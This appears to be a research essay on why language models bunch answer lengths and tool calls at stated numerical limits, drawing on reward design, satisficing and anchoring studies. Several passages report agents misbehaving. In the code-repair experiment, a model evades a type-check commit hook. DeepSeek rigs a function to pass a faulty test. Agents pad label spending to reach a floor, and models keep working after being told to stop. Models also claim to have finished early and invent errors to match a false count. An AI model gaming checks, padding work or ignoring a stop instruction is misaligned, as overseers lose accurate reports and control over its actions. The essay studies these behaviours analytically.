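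Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *To Call or Not to Call* that models frequently exceeded explicit limits on tool calls. Their framework applies a limit to a whole set of questions, so the total may be harder to track than the number of searches for one answer.

The same study shows how much models can differ in their tool use when they have no budget. When asked to describe 500 people, places and other entities with a search tool available, Llama 3.2 3B searched every time and Mistral 3.1 24B never did. A limit of 200 searches would constrain Llama but not Mistral, so an average across the two would be useless for detecting bunching.

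Agents can also fail to follow a numerical rule when they have to judge what counts towards the number. In one version of the experiment by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, the prompt told agents to answer after five useless results in a row. The models called the failing tool's results useless at least 97 percent of the time. Yet two of the four open models did not follow the rule at all, and Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it only partly. When the harness enforced the rule instead, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B typically answered on the sixth action, whether the overall limit was eight or 16.

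A visible count of calls makes bunching possible but doesn't guarantee it. Where agents bunched at a cap, they could see a counter and were working on questions that they couldn't resolve with a broken tool. They had no natural stopping point, so they tended to stop at the deadline. In the customer service tasks, the agent could also see how many calls remained, but it usually finished helping the customer after about seven calls. The model may matter as much as the task, since Qwen3-32B mostly stopped before the deadline even with the broken tool.

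The most direct test would combine features of these experiments. Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with limits on rounds of interaction, which an agent can count exactly. If the agent could also give up at any time, this would show whether stating a limit has more effect when the agent can track it. Adding generous limits would show whether agents make unnecessary calls just because the limit allows them.

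### Minimum spending and padding

All the experiments described so far concern caps. A June 2026 experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 included a floor, and shows what an agent may do when it has to keep using its budget after it would otherwise stop. The agent had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produce poems that a judge would score highly. The judge was another copy of Opus 4.6, whose preferences the agent had to discover. The agent could send batches of poems to the judge for scoring, and each score, called a label, counted toward a budget.

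With budgets of 100 or 1,000 labels, the agent used most of them. As the budget grew, it used more labels in total but a smaller share of the budget, and with 10,000 it often stopped with thousands left. The rise in total use doesn't show that larger budgets encouraged the agent to use more labels, since the smaller budgets may have kept it from using as many as it otherwise would have.

The floor came from a rule about submissions. When the agent tried to submit its final prompt, the software saved the prompt but returned a message that the final evaluation would be available only after the agent had used 95 percent of its labels (at least 9,500 of a budget of 10,000). The agents then used nearly the whole budget, but much of the extra use was padding. Late in the run, they sent very large batches to the judge, using prompts they had already tested.

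This is the clearest observed case of padding to a floor. A large batch takes one action, however many labels it uses, so it was the easiest way to reach the required total. The extra labels did little for the final scores. They give a more precise estimate of how well an old prompt performs, but they don't improve the prompt. Sixteen times as many labels would reduce the standard error to a quarter.

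The agents had already tried to submit, so the floor was binding and they had to spend more to comply. Their spending near 9,500 labels therefore isn't evidence that the floor led agents to spend less than they otherwise would have. The experiment does show that extra units may add little when the agent has no further use for them. Similarly, an agent required to run at least 20 searches could repeat old queries until it reached 20.

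Another version asked for more effort without requiring a total number of labels, so the agents had no reason to pad their count. Each time the agent submitted, the software saved its prompt and told it to work harder and look for further improvements. In 13 of 15 runs with a budget of 10,000 labels, the agent eventually said that it had run out of useful ideas or could make no more progress. It kept replying but stopped buying labels, with more than half its budget left on average. One agent declared its solution optimal after using 3,400 labels.

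In a third version, a fresh copy replaced the agent each time it submitted. The copy received the saved prompt, its predecessor's summary and all the earlier test results. This increased the number of labels used and produced some of the highest final scores. Regularly condensing the text of the agent's earlier work had a similar benefit. Useful work was therefore still available when agents facing the floor turned to padding, and many of the agents that said nothing more could be done were probably wrong.

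Liu and colleagues also found that an agent could benefit from calls it would otherwise have left unused. Their system checked each answer and, even after accepting one, started a new attempt if any budget remained. With a limit of 100 searches, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 87.3 searches and answered 24.6 percent of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 18.7 percent when the system stopped at the first answer it accepted. The software decided how to use the remaining budget, so the agent never had to make up work to reach a set number of searches.

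## What training rewards predict

Tax economists can predict where people will bunch because they know the tax schedule. The closest equivalent for a language model is the set of rewards its developer used in training. The finished model no longer receives these rewards, but if its training was thorough, it should write roughly as if they still applied.

Most of the rewards in this section are used with a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, notes that when every answer in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

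### Notches, slopes and kinks in rewards

A program that checks for at least 500 words creates a notch in the reward. An answer of 499 words earns 0, while answers of 500 and 1,400 words both earn 1, so the check alone gives a model no reason to stop near 500. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) describes this kind of training, in which programs check constraints attached to ordinary requests and the model earns a reward for each constraint it meets. Once every answer in a group passes, the check has no further effect on training.

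A length penalty does give a reason to stop. If every word costs the same, the penalty is a plain slope with no threshold anywhere. Many published penalties instead compare an answer with others to the same prompt. In one that *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) examines, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

1 − α × s((L − m) / d)

where L is the answer's length, m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to that prompt, and s is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With α set to 1, a correct answer of average length earns 0.5. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.73, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.27. This shortens answers in general, but it doesn't favour any particular length.

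A penalty that starts at a set length creates a kink. The one in *DAPO* is zero for answers of up to 16,384 tokens. Beyond that it is

(16,384 − L) / 4,096

until it reaches −1 at 20,480 tokens, where the software cuts the answer off. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so beyond the kink another 1,000 tokens cost 0.24 and are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 12 percentage points. Answers that would have run slightly past 16,384 tokens should therefore gather there. But the prompt never mentions that number, so the pile would also appear in a control arm. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the same system to train agents that repair software, so unstated kinks could affect the length of agents' runs too.

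Other rewards peak at a number in the prompt. The *LARFT* reward described earlier, max(0, 1 − |L − c|/c), is one example. Its slope depends on the target c, because a miss of one word costs a tenth of the reward when the target is 10 words but only 1/4,000 when it is 4,000. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, charge a fixed price per token instead. Their prompts end with an instruction to think for n tokens, and the reward is

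(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |n − L|

They also designed a reward for maximums. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

α(n − L) + 0.5, limited to values between 0 and 1

A correct answer exactly at the limit earns half the full reward. If α is again 0.0003, the reward reaches 1 at 1,667 tokens below the limit and 0 at 1,667 tokens above it. The reward has the same slope on both sides of the limit, so it has neither a kink nor a notch there. This reward should keep answers well below the limit. The model trained on it sometimes needed only half as many tokens as the model trained on exact targets.

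A reward can also be flat across a range. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, had another model predict a suitable range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. The length reward is

- L / 2,700 below the range
- 1 inside it
- (max − L) / (max − 3,300) above it

where max is the longest length that can earn any length reward. Both ends of the range are kinks, but inside it the length reward is the same for 2,750 words as for 3,250. Other parts of the reward, such as a score for writing quality, determine where in the range the answers settle.

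### Where a model should aim

A notch combined with a slope gives a precise prediction. Suppose training pays 1 for an answer of at least N words and deducts c for every word. The model can't control its length exactly, so its answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It can choose only μ. The expected reward is

Φ((μ − N)/σ) − cμ

where Φ gives the probability of passing. Aiming one word higher costs c and raises the probability of passing by φ((μ − N)/σ)/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. At the best aim these are equal, so

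φ((μ − N)/σ) = cσ

The bell curve is symmetric, so there is one solution on each side of N. The lower one is the worst aim in its neighbourhood, because below N each extra word adds more to the chance of passing than the word before it. The best aim is the solution above N:

μ = N + σ × √(−2 ln(cσ√(2π)))

With a floor of 500 words and a cost of 0.001 per word, a standard deviation of 40 words gives cσ = 0.04. The standard normal curve has a height of 0.04 at 2.14 standard deviations from its centre, so the model should aim for 586 words. The table gives the results for four levels of control. The standard deviations of 27 and 76 words are the earlier estimates for Qwen3-8B with and without a running word count.

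| Standard deviation | Best aim | Below 500 words | 500 to 539 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 527 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 27 words | 563 | 1.0% | 19% |
| 40 words | 586 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 76 words | 638 | 3.4% | 6% |

A model with better control over length has a narrower spread of lengths and also aims closer to the minimum. The same reward could therefore produce obvious bunching in one model and no detectable bunching in another.

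The size of the penalty matters less. With a standard deviation of 40 words, cutting the penalty per word to a tenth raises the best length to aim for only from 586 to 621 words. With no penalty, there is no best length, because a longer answer is always slightly more likely to reach the minimum. At a penalty of 0.002 per word, writing 500 words cancels the whole reward, so the model would do best to write nothing. Real training would also reward content, which this calculation leaves out.

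For a cap, the same reasoning puts the best aim below the limit. If a response earns a reward of 1 for staying within 500 words and 0.001 for each word, the best aim is 473 words when the standard deviation of its length is 10 words, and 414 when it is 40. When errors grow in proportion to length, the safety margin grows almost in proportion too.

### Opposing predictions for floors and caps

The direction of the pull depends on what training rewarded besides passing the check.

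| Also rewarded | Answers under a floor | Answers under a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass by any amount | Pass by any amount |
| Fewer words | Gather just above the floor | Stay well below the cap |
| More words | Run well past the floor | Gather just below the cap |
| Closeness to the number | Gather at the floor | Gather at the cap |

The predictions for fewer and more words apply mainly to binding thresholds, because a general length penalty applies whether or not the prompt contains a number. Suppose the value of extra content balances the penalty at 800 words on some task. A floor of 500 words doesn't change that balance, since an 800-word answer already passes, and the penalty has shortened answers in the control arm just as much. The penalty can create a pile at the floor only by lowering the model's natural length, which makes the floor binding on more tasks.

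For the same reason, a general preference for long answers doesn't explain why a slack cap of 1,000 words lengthened answers in the experiment by Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan. That preference would also have lengthened the answers given without a cap.

Rewards can pull answers toward a threshold from the slack side only if training treats prompts with numbers differently from other prompts. This could happen if a program that checks constraints replaces the quality judge on those prompts. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) warns that rewarding only constraint satisfaction can neglect response quality, and proposes a correction that trains for both. If content earned no reward on prompts with numbers, and length were still penalized, the highest-reward response to "at least 500 words" would be slightly over 500 words on every subject.

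Rewards for closeness also treat these prompts differently, and some developers have attached such rewards to limits. *BudgetThinker* (2025) trains models to keep to a token budget B with a length reward of

max(1 − γ((B − L)/B)², 0)

The length reward peaks at the budget, so unused tokens reduce it. The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so answers should cluster loosely near the budget. If γ is 1, an answer that uses 90 percent of the budget loses 1 percent of the length reward, and one that uses half loses 25 percent.

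The mismatch between wording and reward is clearer in the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the South Korean company Naver. The developers added "Think for maximum N tokens" to the prompts, with five values of N between 1,024 and 16,384. For about 300 training steps they used the exact-target reward from *L1*, so the prompt stated a maximum while the reward penalised the model for using less. They then trained for about 100 steps with the maximum-length reward, which would have weakened the model's tendency to use all N tokens but may not have removed it.

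Training on exact targets could also affect how a model treats numbers in later prompts. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model whose developers gave it exact thinking lengths from a small set, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. A model trained mostly to hit numbers, rather than stay above or below them, might aim for 500 words whether the prompt says "exactly", "at least" or "at most". To test this, a researcher could train a model only on exact targets, then give it minimums and maximums that its usual output would already meet.

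### Experiments that changed the reward

The best evidence that the shape of a reward moves the lengths of answers comes from Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions*. They trained two small models to summarise news articles, with limits and targets between 50 and 150 words. The prompts asked for exactly, about, within or more than a given number of words, or for a length between two numbers. Only the reward differed between versions of each model:

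- **Pass or fail:** 1 for meeting the instruction and 0 otherwise.
- **Plateau:** a penalty for each word of violation, and the same top reward for every summary that complies.
- **Proximity:** a penalty for violations and a gentler one for summaries that comply but are more than 10 percent away from the number. One version of this reward was linear and the other exponential.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B on English articles, with 200 test prompts for each instruction. Unused words are the number of words by which a summary falls short of 90 percent of its cap, and surplus words are the number by which it exceeds 110 percent of its floor. Summaries closer to the cap or floor count as zero. The averages are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a word.

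| Reward | Met the cap | Average unused words | Met the floor | Average surplus words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 99.0% | 32.8 | 28.5% | 5.7 |
| Pass or fail | 95.5% | 23.5 | 73.0% | 19.7 |
| Plateau | 96.5% | 19.2 | 88.0% | 17.9 |
| Proximity, exponential | 61.5% | 0.4 | 96.0% | 3.0 |
| Proximity, linear | 56.5% | 0.2 | 89.0% | 2.5 |

The results under a floor match what the reward schedules predict. The pass-or-fail and plateau rewards taught the model to comply but not to stop soon afterwards. The proximity rewards achieved at least as much compliance with far fewer surplus words.

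The original model almost always complied with a cap, usually with many words to spare. Training with proximity rewards eliminated nearly all of that unused space, but it also made the model exceed the cap on about 40 percent of prompts. The exponential reward explains these violations. With a cap of 100 words, it gives 0.95 to a 105-word summary but only 0.82 to a 50-word summary, which complies. It also has no notch at the cap, so the model had no reason to leave a safety margin.

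The pass-or-fail and plateau rewards gave no extra credit for using more of the words allowed under a cap, yet the number of unused words fell from 33 to about 20. Practice with "exactly" and "about" may have taught the model to aim for any number in the prompt. But the original model's summaries were often too short for the other instructions, so training may instead have made all summaries longer. Separate results for a model trained without the exact targets would show which explanation is right.

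The pass-or-fail reward barely helped with exact targets, raising the success rate from 0.5 to 1.0 percent. The model wrote only four summaries per prompt in training, so at the original success rate about 98 percent of groups would have contained no success and provided no training signal. Rewards that rose as the length approached the target reduced the average miss from 37 words to about 6.

These results come from one training run per reward and models with about a billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The second model, Gemma-3-1b, also ended up closer to the numbers under proximity rewards, but without the fall in overall compliance.

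Aggarwal and Welleck found that output lengths cluster more tightly around the target after more training with an exact-target reward. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 700 steps on mathematics problems, with targets drawn at random from 100 to 4,000 tokens. After this training, the model's average output length was within about 3 percent of the target. The root-mean-square error, which also reflects how widely the lengths vary, was 18 percent. Another 500 steps left the average about as accurate but cut the root-mean-square error to 10 percent. The model used the same number of tokens on easy problems as on hard ones, so length depended largely on the target in the prompt rather than on the difficulty of the problem.

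The skill transferred only partly to other subjects. On general knowledge questions, the average length missed the target by 41 percent after the first stage and 24 percent after the second. Errors were largest at high targets, where there was probably little left to reason about.

*LARFT* adds evidence from visible text. Its training data had 8,732 requests with targets from 10 to 4,000 words. On a benchmark of short targets, training with the length reward alone reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average miss from 24 to 9 words, and adding practice at counting its own words reduced it to 7. Training the same model to imitate example answers raised the average miss to 48 words. According to the aim-point calculation, a model that controls length better should leave a smaller margin above a floor, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

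Models can learn about limits from pairs of answers, one better and one worse, as well as from rewards. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes training on 5,954 such pairs, with a length cap added to the prompt. In 1,894 of them, the better answer was the longer one and was exactly ten words under the cap, which taught the model that an answer just under the cap is better than a shorter one. In another 1,083 pairs, the worse answer was the one ten words under the cap, so the training was mixed, but on balance it favoured writing close to the cap.

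The results moved in that direction. After ordinary training on pairs without caps, Llama-3-8B-Instruct broke 7.1 percent of caps and averaged 143 words. After the training with caps, it broke 3.1 percent but averaged 161 words. Its compliant answers must have moved closer to their caps, unless the few answers that still broke them had become extremely long. Most of these caps were binding, because the model averaged nearly 300 words without them.

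### Length bias in preference training

Before 2025, the usual concern was that training made answers too long. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reviews studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that people and models tended to prefer the longer of two answers, and that training on these preferences produced longer answers. In one test from that period, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded almost half of the length limits. Benchmark designers had begun to adjust scores for length, but this doesn't change the reward used to train the model.

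The bias toward longer answers persists, but developers now have better ways to counter it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training on preference scores doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) explains the proposed alternative, which multiplies each answer's quality score by a factor that depends on its length relative to the group's average. With that change, the average length stayed almost the same (1,178 tokens), while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

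*One Bias After Another* (2026) examined models that score answers, including some whose training was meant to remove length bias. The correlations between length and score ranged from 0.27 to 0.37, and one attempted correction raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. A positive correlation doesn't prove bias, because longer answers may sometimes deserve higher scores.

Training rewards affect bunching mainly by changing how long a model's answers are when the instructions set no limit. If training doubled that length, more caps would force the model to shorten its answers, and fewer floors would force it to lengthen them. A strong length penalty would have the opposite effect. Two versions of the same model could therefore bunch at different kinds of threshold, even if they interpreted instructions in the same way.

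### Unpublished rewards and hidden reasoning

Researchers usually can't check these predictions against the strongest commercial models, because developers rarely publish the rewards they use in training. *DAPO* says that reports on leading reasoning models omit key training details. Even when a developer publishes a reward formula, it may be only one of many and may apply to just one kind of task.

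Many length rewards also target reasoning, which users may never see, rather than the final answer. *LACONIC* (2026), for instance, kept the average length of a small model's responses to math problems near budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. If a response has 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 700-token answer, training can remove 500 tokens of reasoning without changing the answer. We therefore can't predict from a penalty on total length whether the answer will stop near a 500-word floor.

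The reasoning and the final answer can also grow separately. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model from NVIDIA, notes that most of the growth in length during preference training came from the reasoning, although the judge scored only the final answer. The developers therefore gave reasoning and answers separate length terms, with equal weights. Similarly, Aggarwal and Welleck found that at the largest budgets, their model's final solutions stopped growing and the extra tokens went into reasoning.

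A researcher could test this directly by training two copies of an open model, one penalized for longer final answers and the other rewarded for them, and then giving both the floors and caps from the experiment proposed earlier. If slack thresholds moved answers in the same way in both copies, the general reward for length could not be the cause.

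## Satisficing, anchoring and literal reading compared

If rewards for length don't explain why answers move towards a threshold they would have met anyway, the cause may be how a model interprets the number or decides when to stop. A literal reading can't explain the movement, because "at least 500 words", read literally, only rules out shorter answers.

### Stopping at good enough

Economic theory traditionally assumed that people choose the best of all their options. The economist Herbert Simon objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that this would require people to put a value on every possible outcome, and that there was no evidence that they make such calculations in complicated situations.

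Simon proposed a simpler procedure. A person sets an aspiration level, the minimum outcome they consider satisfactory, then examines the options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. Someone selling a house might set the level at $15,000 and accept the first offer that reaches it, even if another buyer might pay $25,000. The level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Simon later called this behaviour satisficing.

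A satisficing model could treat a floor of 500 words as its aspiration level for length. It would then stop once the text seemed long enough, even if the subject needed 900 words. But if the model's standard is a full answer to the question, a floor below the length of that answer would not affect when it stops.

Another policy is to weigh the benefit of further work against the effort it takes. Suppose an agent finds an adequate source on its fourth search. A satisficer stops there. An agent that weighs effort continues only if the improvement it expects from a fifth search outweighs the effort of searching. If the improvement is worth 2 points and the effort counts for 3, this agent also stops after four searches, so the number of searches doesn't show which policy it followed. Reducing the effort to 1 point would distinguish the two policies, because only the agent that weighs effort would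 continue.

An aspiration level can even be the best possible policy. Simon proved that the seller's ideal acceptance price on any day equals the sale price they can expect if they reject that day's offers and choose well afterwards. Suppose one offer arrives each day, with every price between 10,000 and 20,000 dollars equally likely, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. The last offer will average 15,000 dollars, so the seller should accept anything above that on the second-to-last day. The expected sale price going into that day is then 16,250 dollars, which is the ideal acceptance price for the day before that. A seller who worked this out would look just like a satisficer whose standards fell over time. Simon noted that the calculation requires almost complete information about future offers, and thought that people adjust their price by trial and error instead.

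Satisficing has an odd consequence when the goal is out of reach. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse an agent that repeatedly chooses the action with the highest value of

share of past tries × (average reward − aspiration level)

Suppose an agent has tried action A 40 times out of 50, with an average of 0.5, and action B the other 10 times, with an average of 0.4. If its aspiration level is 0.45, A scores 0.04 and B scores −0.01, so the agent stays with A. If the level is 0.8, A scores −0.24 and B scores −0.08, so the agent switches to B even though B has the lower average. Because neither action can meet the higher level, the agent never settles on one.

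Something similar may have happened to the agents that Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave a broken search tool. An agent that searches until it gets a useful result has no reason to stop before its last permitted action if the tool never returns one. Satisficing can therefore cause bunching at a cap even if the agent isn't aiming for that number.

### What "at least" suggests

People often infer more from a phrase than it literally means, so a model that writes 550 words when asked for at least 500 may have understood the request well.

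Linguists have studied such inferences in statements of fact. Geurts and Nouwen (2007) argued in *At Least et al* that "at least three girls snored" differs in meaning from "more than two girls snored". On their account, "at least three" means that three certainly did and that more may have. Neither sentence normally suggests that exactly three girls snored, whereas "three girls snored" does.

However, both "more than" and "at least" can suggest an upper limit. *Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals* (Carcassi, 2022) gives an example from earlier research in which "more than 10" seems to suggest that the number is no more than 20, but not that it is no more than 13. Cummins, Sauerland and Solt (2012), in *Granularity and scalar implicature in numerical expressions*, explain such limits by how coarse the scale is. If the speaker is counting in tens and the true number is above 20,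 "more than 20" would have been more informative than "more than 10". They argue that "at least" can carry a similar suggestion.

By the same logic, a user who wanted 1,000 words would have asked for at least 1,000, so "at least 500" suggests an answer between 500 and 1,000 words. If the user is thinking in hundreds, the range might be 500 to 600. Neither range gives the model a reason to stop at 510, so a pragmatic reading would fit answers spread loosely over a few hundred words better than answers bunched just above the floor. A floor of 487 words suggests a finer scale, so the range above it should be narrower.

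These findings may not carry over to instructions, because someone who sets a requirement isn't reporting a quantity. But the pragmatic account makes a distinctive prediction. If the prompt explains that a website rejects posts shorter than 500 words, the number is no longer strong evidence of the length the user has in mind, so the model should go back to its natural length whenever that is above 500 words.

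### Anchoring and imitation

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. A common explanation is that they start from the number and adjust too little. If a model would write 800 words without a limit, anchoring would make its answer shorter when given a minimum of 500 words and longer when given a maximum of 1,200, though it would probably move only part of the way to either number. An irrelevant number, as in "This is request number 500 today", should have a similar effect.

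A model could also bunch at a threshold by imitating human writing, without inferring what the user wants or following a rule for stopping. Models learn from school essays, abstracts and application forms written to word limits. If these texts cluster at their limits, a model could reproduce the pattern. Researchers need to check whether they do, for instance by comparing abstracts submitted to conferences with limits of 250 and 300 words.

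If imitation is the cause, outputs should cluster more at limits that people often set, such as 500 words, than at unusual ones, such as 487. The clustering should also appear in a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Imitation is a less plausible explanation for clustering in the number of tool calls agents make, because few human texts record someone working within a budget of eight searches.

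### Predictions of each account

The table includes the training incentives discussed in the previous section. The satisficing row describes a model that uses the threshold as its aspiration level. A harder task takes more work to reach the same result. Partial credit means the prompt promises credit for useful work beyond the threshold.

| Account | Slack floor | Slack cap | Irrelevant number | Harder task | Stated reason for the number | Partial credit for exceeding it |
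|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reading, weighing effort | No change | No change | No change | Less work if success is unlikely | No change | More work, depending on the size of the credit |
| Satisficing | Output shrinks to the number | No change | No change | Standards fall, or work continues until the cap | No change | More work only if it changes what counts as enough |
| Pragmatic reading | Output shrinks to a range above the number | Output moves towards the size the cap suggests | No change | Little change | Effect fades if the reason explains the number | More work, because the user wants more |
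| Anchoring | Output shrinks part of the way | Output grows part of the way | Output moves towards it | Stronger pull if the model is less certain | Little change | Little change |
| Imitation | Output clusters where human texts do | Output clusters where human texts do | No change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Training incentives | Output shrinks if training rewarded closeness or neglected content | Output grows if training rewarded closeness | Little change | Depends on the reward | Little change | More work if training used similar grading |

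### Giving up on harder tasks

The clearest evidence on difficulty comes from a code repair experiment. It adapted a task from *Why do models task game*, a 2026 post about models that appear to complete tasks without really doing so. Qwen3-Coder-30B, the open model that Nabi and colleagues also used, first had to write a script that blocked commits (changes saved to the project's official history) while a type checker, a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data, still found errors. It then had to add a small file to a Python package and commit the change. The prompt included an instruction to fix any errors that came up. The package already contained 10, 51 or 258 errors, and the researchers ran each version 100 times.

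| Errors in the package | Runs that quit without committing | Runs that quit without editing anything to fix errors | Median steps before quitting | Runs that committed by evading the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 | 25 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 | 33 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 | 22 |

As the number of errors rose, the model gave up sooner and usually made no repairs, but it didn't clearly cheat more often. Anchoring explains this poorly, because a larger number led to less work.

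The researchers then added a paragraph about grading to the version with 258 errors. When credit was offered only for a clean commit, one run in 100 began repairs that the type checker confirmed, compared with two when grading was not mentioned. When credit was proportional to the errors fixed, 41 runs began such repairs, but none finished them. Under each grading rule, 12 runs evaded the check.

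An agent that weighs effort against reward would behave this way. If it is unlikely to fix all 258 errors, it has little reason to start under all-or-nothing grading, but it does have a reason if each fix earns credit.

Satisficing is also consistent with these runs, because aspiration levels fall when success is hard to reach. In one run, the model declared that its script was working correctly because the script had blocked the commit, and stopped there. Partial credit could have changed which results the model accepted as adequate. The model could also have inferred from it that the user would welcome an incomplete repair, which is a pragmatic explanation. The model doesn't write out its reasoning, so the runs don't show whether it estimated how much work the repairs would take.

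Varying the amount of partial credit could help, because an agent that weighs effort should respond to larger rewards. *Why do models task game* reports such a test with a different model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, and a different task. The model had to write a function that recognises prime numbers and passes six tests. One test wrongly required the function to say that 7 is not prime, so an honest solution passed only five. The model more often rigged its function to pass the faulty test when five passes earned nothing than when they earned five sixths of the reward. But when five passes earned some reward, the size of that reward made no difference.

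DeepSeek's cheating seems to have depended mainly on whether an honest answer would count as a complete failure. This pattern is closer to an aspiration level than to a careful weighing of benefits, although the experiment measured cheating rather than effort.

Some models also keep working when there is nothing left to gain. In another task from the post, a model had to get a dashboard's display time under 150 milliseconds. When it was just short of this goal, it received a message that its changes would be deleted and no further work was needed. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash often continued anyway, and Gemini did so even after an instruction to end the session. In one run, DeepSeek had reached about 158 milliseconds and decided to make one more attempt because it was so close.

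This is hard to explain as a trade-off between effort and benefit, since a faster dashboard no longer had any value. A satisficer that had adopted 150 milliseconds as its own standard would have continued because it had not yet met it.

Other behaviour doesn't look like satisficing. When a user asked what a computing environment was for, Gemini 3.5 Flash explored it for an average of 13.6 steps and a maximum of 80, far more than it needed to answer. DeepSeek averaged 4.9. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which models stop early and claim to have finished, mostly on larger or harder tasks. This evidence comes from using the models, not from a controlled experiment, but it suggests that difficulty also affects when models stop on tasks other than the repair task.

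### Sensitivity to suggestions

A number in a prompt may work as a hint about what the user expects, so experiments with other kinds of hints are relevant. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) adapted a game that researchers had designed for people. The player sees several baskets of prizes, spends points to uncover how many of each prize a basket contains, and then chooses one basket. Some rounds include a nudge, such as a default basket that the player can accept or decline.

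In Dolan (2026), *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, models often followed these nudges more readily than people did. People chose the default about 88 percent of the time, while several models chose it 99 to 100 percent of the time. People took 35 percent of the random suggestions made at the start of a round, and many models took far more. When a suggestion came after the first choice, people followed it 25 percent of the time, but some models did so only 7 to 13 percent of the time. The position of a number in the prompt might similarly affect how much it influences a model.

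None of the nudges was a numerical threshold, and the results have several possible explanations. A default is often a recommendation, so a model that accepts it may be reasonably inferring what the designer intended. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study that tested eight older models, suggests that training on human feedback may have made models too eager to agree with users.

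The earlier version also tests satisficing more directly, because it recorded how much each model uncovered before choosing. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without uncovering anything. GPT-4o Mini uncovered a lot, often in multiples of five, as if working through whole rows or columns. In rounds without a default, it earned about 143 points after costs, compared with 161 for people and 150 for random choices. Neither model was satisficing, because a satisficer looks until it finds an acceptable option and then stops. The other six models searched in a way that was more like people's.

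### Relevant and irrelevant numbers

Language models anchor on irrelevant numbers, at least when they make estimates. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models pairs of business scenarios that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the decision. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. The effect was large, at 1.89 standard deviations, but was measured in only five scenarios.

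More reasoning didn't reduce the effect. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering did reduce it in all five scenarios, though with so few scenarios the reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The same instruction could be added to a prompt that sets a minimum word count. If it reduced the bunching, that would suggest anchoring.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced anchoring inside Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. High and low anchors appeared to act through shared pathways within a model. The pathways matched less reliably between a base model and its instruction-trained version, so later training seems to change how a model processes an anchor. Training and anchoring may therefore partly overlap as explanations for bunching.

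Neither study measured how much a model writes. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) offers a closer comparison. Six models listed the language errors in 123 short passages, and the prompt gave a false total, either two above or two below the true number. Moving from the low total to the high one, a difference of four, lengthened the lists of the four GPT and Claude models by 3.28 to 3.74 errors, but those of the two Gemini models by only 0.14 to 0.21.

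The stated total could override the number of errors a model would otherwise have reported. Without a stated total, GPT-5.4 listed an average of 7.3 errors too many. When the prompt overstated the total by two, the model listed exactly two too many for every passage. Models sometimes invented errors to match the number, much as the agents facing a 95 percent spending rule had padded their use of labels. When told to find six errors in a passage with four, GPT-4o listed one real error and five false ones.

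Yang points out that anchoring, copying the number and following the instruction would all produce these results. In the prompt, the user stated that the passage had "exactly" that many errors, so a model that took the count as correct would search for all of them.

Together, the results of this study and the essay experiment weaken the idea that some models are simply more susceptible to numbers than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely responded to a false error count, yet a 1,000-word cap lengthened its essays by 56 percent. It may treat a word limit as guidance about what the user wants and an error count as a claim it can check. But Gemini missed many errors under every prompt, so it may have found no more errors to list.

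### Explaining the effect of caps

Satisficing alone does not explain why a slack cap lengthens answers. An answer that was good enough at 422 words doesn't become inadequate because the user would allow 1,000. A literal reading doesn't explain it either, since the 422-word answer already complies with the cap. If the cap raises the model's idea of an adequate answer, then the model's interpretation of the cap explains the extra length, and satisficing explains only why the model eventually stops.

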